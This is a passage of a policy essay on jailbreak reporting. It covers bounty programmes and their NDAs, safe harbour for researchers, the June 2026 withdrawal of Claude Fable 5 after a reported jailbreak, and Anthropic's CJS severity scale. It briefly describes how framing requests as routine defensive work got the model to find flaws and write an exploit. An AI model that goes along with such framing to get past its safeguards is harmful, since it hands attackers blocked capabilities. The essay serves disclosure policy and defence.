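Contests are another way to get paid for finding jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one in which 339 participants tried to get past eight levels of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic paid four teams $55,000 in total. One of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another came close. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunch, in October 2026, offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading vendors. Contests attract many more testers than an invitation list, but they suit people who go looking for jailbreaks. Somebody who comes across one by chance, or sees it on a forum, needs a reporting channel that is open at the time.

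### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic's two programmes give finders very different rights. The CBRN bounty grew out of the 2024 scheme, which *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced with rewards of up to $15,000. For the next round, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 and tested safety classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Participation was by invitation, which Anthropic said would let it give testers timely feedback.

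Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the programme's secrecy rule, which bars participants from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even one the company has already resolved. The rule sets no end date, so a tester who found a universal jailbreak in 2025 could still be unable to describe it years later, after Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

The cyber programme has almost none of these restrictions. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They can also report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anthropic's existing disclosure policy for software flaws has similar terms, supporting researchers' right to publish and asking only to coordinate the timing. However, the cyber programme pays nothing, so a skilled tester has to choose between being paid and being free to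 share their findings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, when the company badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing fits, but the two kinds of information also differ in how long they stay useful to attackers. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can patch it, which makes the model's answer much less useful, while correct instructions for making a nerve agent keep working. That is a good reason for stricter rules about CBRN answers, but it doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to tell a second vendor that the same jailbreak works on its model.

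In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information related to biological threats. The person reporting a jailbreak need not have devised it, so a forum moderator or an ordinary reader could send a report. For publicly shared prompts, this may be more useful than a bounty for new jailbreaks, because attackers can already read the text and the vendor may not have seen it.

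### Who judges the report

The vendor decides whether a reported jailbreak is real, how serious it is and how much to pay for it. The bio bounty's five questions give testers a definite target, but OpenAI still decides whether the model's answers are good enough to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that both companies grade CBRN submissions against criteria that testers never see. In April OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, and kept discretion over smaller awards for partial success. If OpenAI rejected a submission, the participant would get no prize and would still have to keep the findings secret.

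A vendor also has a reason to rate a jailbreak's severity low, because admitting to a serious one damages its reputation. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several vendors before release and has better contacts than most outsiders. Yet the two men say that vendors listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Testers, in turn, have reasons to exaggerate, since higher severity brings them more money and attention. Independent grading would help with both problems, and a published scale would at least let outsiders check a vendor's reasoning, as Anthropic's draft CJS scale does for cyber jailbreaks.

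Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors may stay silent to limit their legal liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that records its models' risks may be creating evidence for a later negligence suit. By that reasoning, a vendor is safer if it never acknowledges a report. The incentive is real, but there is little evidence that it drives vendors' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic invite reports despite facing the same liability, and an understaffed safety team would also explain an unanswered email.

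The number of reports is a more ordinary obstacle. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes technology companies struggling to find real vulnerabilities among the many poorly researched reports written with AI. GitHub responded to the same problem by splitting its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's public bounty rules require a working demonstration of every flaw and let the company close AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical.

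Jailbreak reports probably take even more work to check. An engineer can run a piece of exploit code and see whether it works, but only a specialist can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is accurate, and nobody should test it by following the instructions. This is the best practical argument for admitting testers by application. But it only supports limiting who gets a quick, expert review, and a vendor could do that without requiring permanent secrecy from the testers it admits.

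### The case against indefinite NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder shouldn't publish a dangerous jailbreak before the vendor has had time to respond, but they object that the NDAs continue after that point. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder can privately tell other affected companies even during the embargo. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication, and Anthropic's covers resolved jailbreaks as well as open ones.

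They say secrecy terms harm two groups. The first is other vendors. If a universal jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder may be breaking the contract by warning the competitor, so finders of the most dangerous jailbreaks face the greatest legal uncertainty. The second is governments and the public, who can't learn how many serious jailbreaks testers have found or how long vendors took to respond.

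The terms may also drive capable people away. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the NDA was a lot to ask even though the subject matched their interests. The terms annoy some people with relevant skills, but these comments don't show how many testers stay away, and the vendors have not published figures on this.

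Researchers who stay away from the bounties can post the jailbreak on X, sell it or keep quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that they have nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which publishes an email address for jailbreaks of every kind. But Anthropic promises no reply or reward for emailed reports and sets no terms for publication, so the finder has little reason to email the company rather than post publicly. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could lead a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

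OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds the flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws it discovers in other people's software. In certain circumstances, OpenAI may share these with coordinators such as CERT/CC, government bodies such as CISA, or the public without the vendor's consent. Participants in its bio bounty have no corresponding right if OpenAI is slow to fix what they report. A jailbreak is a different sort of flaw, but the policy shows that OpenAI understands why a finder needs some recourse when a vendor doesn't respond.

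Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to do four things:

- **Narrow the NDAs.** An NDA should continue to cover harmful answers and full prompts. Testers should be able to describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the jailbreak or an agreed period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected vendors.
- **Publish the grading criteria.** These should be detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Where a vendor grades its own reports, a tester should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the vendor overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the published statistics should count it.
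- **Keep channels open all year.** They should cover many kinds of harm, including both CBRN and cyber, and replace programmes that last a month or two and target a single product.
- **Share jailbreak data with other vendors.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement under which its members can do this. The two men want vendors to use it heavily and to disclose how much they use it.

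When the essay appeared in August 2026, vendors had already partly met some of these demands. OpenAI had made its bio bounty permanent in July, and Anthropic's cyber programme has roughly the publication terms demanded in the essay. Neither company had changed its secrecy terms for CBRN jailbreaks, the point of sharpest disagreement.

### How far the replies go

The strongest argument for a permanent NDA is that CBRN material stays dangerous after the vendor has fixed the jailbreak. The model's answer may contain information that helps a weapon-maker for decades. The prompt can also still work if an attacker rewords it or tries it on another model.

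This justifies keeping the answers and most of the prompts secret permanently, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep both secret anyway. They want testers to be able to publish that a jailbreak existed, roughly what kind it was, how serious it was and how long the vendor took to deal with it. Even this carries some risk, since a skilled attacker might reconstruct a method from a short description. A vendor could reduce that risk by checking the text before publication, with a deadline for objections. A ban with no end date also hides the dates and severity of old jailbreaks, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

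A company can also legitimately use an NDA to keep an unreleased product confidential, though this reason no longer applies once the product is released. Anthropic's 2025 bounty, for example, gave testers early access to classifiers that it had not released.

Google objects to the whole idea of rewarding individual reports. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in useful features and call for protections against large-scale exploitation. Google uses much the same reasoning to argue that jailbreaks need long-term work. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI has similarly told researchers that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

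OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a single universal jailbreak, which undercuts its argument that individual reports don't help. And if the problem does need years of research, the researchers will want detailed examples of successful methods, which Google's thumbs-down button can't collect. The argument is stronger as a reason not to pay for reports. Small variations on a known prompt are easy to produce, so rewarding every jailbreak could cost a vendor a great deal and teach it little. A vendor that doesn't pay can still provide a form that asks how the jailbreak works, acknowledge each report and give the finder a date by which it will respond.

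### Safe harbour

A finder may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the vendor's terms of use, so reporting one means admitting to a violation. The vendor could close the finder's account or, in principle, sue. Many researchers depend on their accounts for other work, and a ban would disrupt that work even if no lawsuit followed.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour is a promise by the vendor not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension for the same work.

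Protecting researchers from account suspension is harder. Requests for malware look the same to an automated monitor whether they come from a researcher or a criminal, and if a vendor exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers could make the same claim. Longpre and co-authors therefore suggested that vendors let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, and that they set up a transparent appeals process for people who believe they were wrongly suspended. Appeals depend less on the vendor's monitoring because they come after the ban, but researchers lose access while they wait for the result.

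Legal safe harbours are now fairly common among vendors whose policies mention AI. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of those policies and in 18% of the others. They did not measure whether the clauses cover jailbreaks, which a safe harbour can easily leave out.

Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. It invites jailbreak reports by email in a separate sentence, without stating that the promise covers them. The promise also depends on whether Anthropic, in its "sole determination", thinks the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic is unlikely to sue people for sending reports it invited, but its policy doesn't guarantee that it won't.

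The policy also does not promise to leave the researcher's account open. Anthropic already has part of what it would need to make that promise, because its public bounty requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name. These labels would let a vendor distinguish known testers from other users and review their activity before suspending them, although the rules do not say that Anthropic uses them this way. Private bounties partly provide a technical safe harbour for the people admitted to them, because the vendor knows who they are and has asked them to attack the model. They do not cover other people, including those who find a jailbreak before hearing of the programme.

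HackerOne has tried to make legal protection more uniform by offering standard safe harbours that companies can adopt. Its records have one field for what it calls its "gold standard" safe harbour and another for a separate AI safe harbour. They list an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, as covered by the gold standard, but both fields were blank in May 2026 for the bounty that replaced it. The blanks don't mean that Anthropic refused, and the bounty still includes the company's own promise not to sue. However, that promise was written for people who find flaws in Anthropic's software, and researchers who test its models for jailbreaks have to rely on it because they can't cite HackerOne's AI safe harbour.

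## When a government acts on a jailbreak report: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Vendors design their bounties and reporting rules assuming they will decide how to respond to a jailbreak. The finder of a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 told the company privately first, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In June 2026 the report also reached the US government, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models three days after releasing them.

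### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations find and repair flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop the public from using those abilities.

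Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon separately found that a request framed as routine defensive work could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. They did not post their finding online.

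Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of the leading models from all companies.

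On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

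Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts its time offline at 18 days.

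### The administration's case

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, defended the directive in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes in detail. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. According to Sacks, they then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

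Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss as minor a bypass that let people use it. The challenge is fair, because Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos by saying how dangerous it was. But it holds only if the bypass gave access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities, which was the point in dispute. Sacks was relaying what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, and he published no technical evidence.

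The word "refused" in the Tom's Hardware headline may also make the exchange sound more deliberate than it was. Herrera and Nolan's source said that the ultimatum came without warning and that Anthropic spent the time arguing that other models could do the same thing. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the technique. It could not have done this in 90 minutes, so of the two options, fixing the model or withdrawing it, only withdrawal was realistic.

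Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the directive was based on a phone call. S&P Global quotes him as saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When an interviewer asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but he did not describe what CAISI had found.

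The jailbreak was probably not the government's only concern, since it does not explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. According to Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

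### Anthropic's defence and the open letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

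Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It warned that if the government made it a rule to withdraw models over a narrow jailbreak, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

Anthropic had also privately asked Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, to review Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She argued that the behaviour was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She also argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that American export rules would still not cover foreign models with similar abilities.

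Moussouris had seen export controls cause this kind of problem before. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and technology exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

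She argues well that the behaviour is valuable, but she goes too far in denying that it was a bypass. Fable 5 refused a direct request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked differently, which fits Anthropic's own broad definition of a jailbreak. Jeremy Kahn also points out in a Fortune report of 15 June 2026 that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process. Calling it a low-severity jailbreak would have avoided this argument.

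Other security specialists supported Moussouris in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. People kept adding their names, so news reports give different numbers of signatories. A Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald reported more than 80 on Sunday 14 June, and Kahn counted about 100 on Monday. By Tuesday there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

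The letter's signatories, who included people from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos, argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would hurt defenders while China's models were improving quickly. The number of signatories is good evidence that defenders valued the models but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper when they signed. Their claim that the models were not unique is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other.

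### What the tests showed

Anthropic ran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. Many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic named eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, that could produce the single exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos and had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the safety margin normally blocks.

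This argument is persuasive about the results Amazon obtained, since an attacker would have gained little from jailbreaking Fable 5 to get something weaker models already provided. It is less conclusive about harder tasks, where the same bypass might still have helped. Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. But Mythos is exceptional because it can find unknown flaws in heavily studied software and combine several into an attack.

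Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model even before the change. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. The 99% figure counts against the first part of her prediction, but the additional flags on harmless requests support the second.

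Most of these findings rest on Anthropic's word:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models found the same flaws | Anthropic's tests. The open letter says that several of these models can do similar work |
| The technique gave no access to Mythos's special abilities | Anthropic, and Moussouris after reading the paper |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
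| The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests | Anthropic, without a figure |
| The old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | CAISI, as Anthropic reports its view |

CAISI's reported view is the closest thing to independent confirmation, but it is a general judgement, and Anthropic does not say that CAISI checked the 99% figure or repeated the tests on weaker models. The judgement is still awkward for the administration because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. Unless CAISI changed its view during June, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had found inadequate.

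### Executive Order 14409 and the directive

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that set out a much gentler approach. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) as Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, so that the director of the NSA could designate the most capable as "covered frontier models". It also told them to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which a developer could:

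- ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Section 3(c) also provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing new models. This only prevents agencies from using section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, so it does not guarantee that companies can release models without a licence. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers.

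The directive was an "is informed" letter, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company by notifying it directly. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can issue one immediately, without the public consultation that precedes an ordinary rule. Kessler said the letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

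Lawyers disagreed about whether the department could use this power on a chatbot. Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that it looks sound at first reading. But export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, and people use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy of the model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Harvard essay describes the underlying question, whether a model's reply to a foreigner is an export, as unsettled, and withdrawing the letter did not resolve it.

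The directive did not break the executive order, but it required Anthropic to get a licence to keep offering a model it had already released, which the order had appeared to rule out. In a letter to the Commerce Department on frontier model export controls, members of the House of Representatives said this appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, who thinks such restrictions may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that they need a transparent process with consistent standards, and he wanted Congress to create one (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

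The voluntary framework would probably not have prevented the episode. Anthropic says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours. The Amazon researchers found their technique afterwards. Early access gives the government more time to look for jailbreaks, but it does not settle what officials should do when somebody finds one in a model already in public use.

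Section 2(d) of the order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days with the NSA, CISA and companies that chose to take part. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks any that are found and helps distribute patches. It could deal with a flaw that a jailbroken model found in a bank's software, but the order gives it no role in dealing with the jailbreak itself.

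### Can one jailbreak justify withdrawing a model?

According to the administration's public account, a single reported jailbreak was enough to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people. This would be unworkable as a general rule, because no vendor is known to have made a model immune to jailbreaks, and the universal ones that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported are more serious than what Amazon found. Officials would have to withdraw most of the leading models or apply the rule selectively, which would leave companies unable to predict who would be next. CyberScoop notes that the directive left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities to find and patch flaws.

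Sacks's post suggests a narrower rule that is easier to defend. The government could intervene when a jailbreak unlocks an exceptionally dangerous ability, a credible source reports it and the vendor will not act. There is a reasonable precautionary argument for moving quickly in such a case, because officials can restore a model after a false alarm but cannot reverse an attack on a bank or power grid. If the government waited two weeks for thorough tests, it might act too late.

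The Amazon report seems to have met only the second of these conditions. The evidence made public does not show that the technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities, and Anthropic had at most three days to respond between the model's release and the directive. CISA's own guidance on software flaws treats two to three business days as a reasonable time just to reply to the person who reported the flaw. An emergency can justify a shorter deadline, but the government should have some evidence that the emergency exists. A few hours of testing on other models would have shown officials whether the reported results were unusual.

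Any sensible rule therefore has to account for a jailbreak's severity, and in June the government and the industry had no shared way to measure it. Anthropic's CJS scale, published the following month, is an attempt to provide one. Officials would also need options between doing nothing and shutting a model down, such as asking a vendor to block a whole category of requests for a few days while testers examine the report. In June, this would have annoyed programmers, but other users could have kept using the model.

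### What the episode means for finders

Amazon followed the usual procedure by going to the vendor first, but the result was still a global shutdown. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the directive also put its own investment at risk. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to have this effect, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials.

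Nobody has measured whether the episode made people less willing to report jailbreaks, but it changed the incentives. Many of the people best able to find a cyber jailbreak use these models in their own work. If they think a report could make the model unavailable for weeks, they have a reason to stay silent, or at least to keep the finding from the government. Independent researchers have more to lose than Amazon, since they lack its lawyers and access to senior officials. On the other hand, a competitor or somebody who wanted attention would have a reason to look for jailbreaks in a company's model and report them directly to the government.

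The threat of a shutdown also worsens the vendor's incentives. It puts far more pressure on a company than the publicity Schneier favoured, and Anthropic did produce a new classifier within weeks. But if any jailbreak can lead to a shutdown, a company is punished when somebody finds a flaw, rather than for leaving it unrepaired, as happens with publicity. It might then prefer stricter NDAs, fewer outside testers and a narrow definition of "jailbreak".

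Seeking an outside opinion may also carry a political risk. Kahn reports that, according to an unnamed source quoted by Axios, Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have worsened its dispute with the White House, where officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat". If this single anonymous account is right, an expert who assesses a jailbreak for a vendor cannot count on officials to judge the assessment on its merits.

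Anthropic has so far become more open, at least about cyber jailbreaks. It launched its unpaid reporting programme and set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. These promises make it less likely that officials will first hear of a problem in a phone call from a company's chief executive. They also mean that finders should expect a serious report to reach the government even if they send it only to Anthropic. Without a public rule about what officials may do with such reports, that could discourage some finders from reporting.

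### The White House Accord and later commitments

No such rule appeared in the following months. Politico reported in June that Anthropic and the government were working on a framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials met the leading AI companies on 4 August to discuss government reviews of models before release, but had no plan to publish the details. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Because the framework is private, independent finders cannot use it to predict what will happen to their reports, even if it covers jailbreaks.

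On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
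2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the corrections.

Mascellino mentions no provision on how to handle a jailbreak report. A jailbreak could count as a problem the company must correct, and an auditor could ask how quickly the company answers finders. But the four layers set no deadline for a response, do not require vendors to warn each other, and do not specify when the government may order a model withdrawn. The reference to models that access systems in unintended ways is a response to incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, which is a different problem from users getting past safeguards.

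The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to possible future laws.

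In December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams, hiring auditors and announcing a plan for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for those controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards could include a procedure for jailbreak reports, but the published commitments do not require one. The Commerce Department has withdrawn its letter to Anthropic but kept the power to send another.

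## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and US officials disagreed in June 2026 about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was and had no shared scale for rating it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded that the whole industry had this problem and began drafting a rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early draft in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

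Vendors need to rank jailbreaks because they can't eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A vendor with several open reports has to choose which to fix first, and governments must decide which deserve their attention. A common scale would also help people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade so differently that one company's top-severity finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

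### The software precedent

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The bug bounty company Intigriti explains that a non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, owns CVSS, so no single software company controls the formula.

Severity ratings often determine deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. If a flaw is on the border between medium and high, the grader's choice moves publication by 15 days.

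Anthropic has borrowed from CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of security flaws. Security teams have spent years supplementing CVSS because they have learned that a severity score is a poor guide by itself. The score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection for an eighth of the repair work. CISA has also stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure, SSVC.

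### How the draft scale works

Anthropic grades a jailbreak on four axes. The first two concern what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two concern how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
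| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only beginner's code would score low on capability gain and high on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which three are real, the attacker still needs that expertise.

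The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores, and the sum gives a provisional level from CJS-1 (low) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

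Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by some constant factor *k*, because *k*ᵃ × *k*ᵇ = *k*ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Anthropic claims only that the scale is logarithmic "in spirit", so the justification is rough. The same reasoning also explains why the zero rule is needed. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger, but it would still get points in a plain sum for being famous and easy to use.

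The zero rule doesn't help with jailbreaks that provide only a little capability gain. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A prompt that barely helps an attacker but is broad, easy to use and public would total 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one kind of attack, takes skill to use and is confidential might total 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Adding the scores ranks the first as more severe, though it is probably not the greater danger.

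Judgment can correct only one of these scores. The grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it, so the second jailbreak could move up while the first would stay where it was. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The vendor has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
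- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings.

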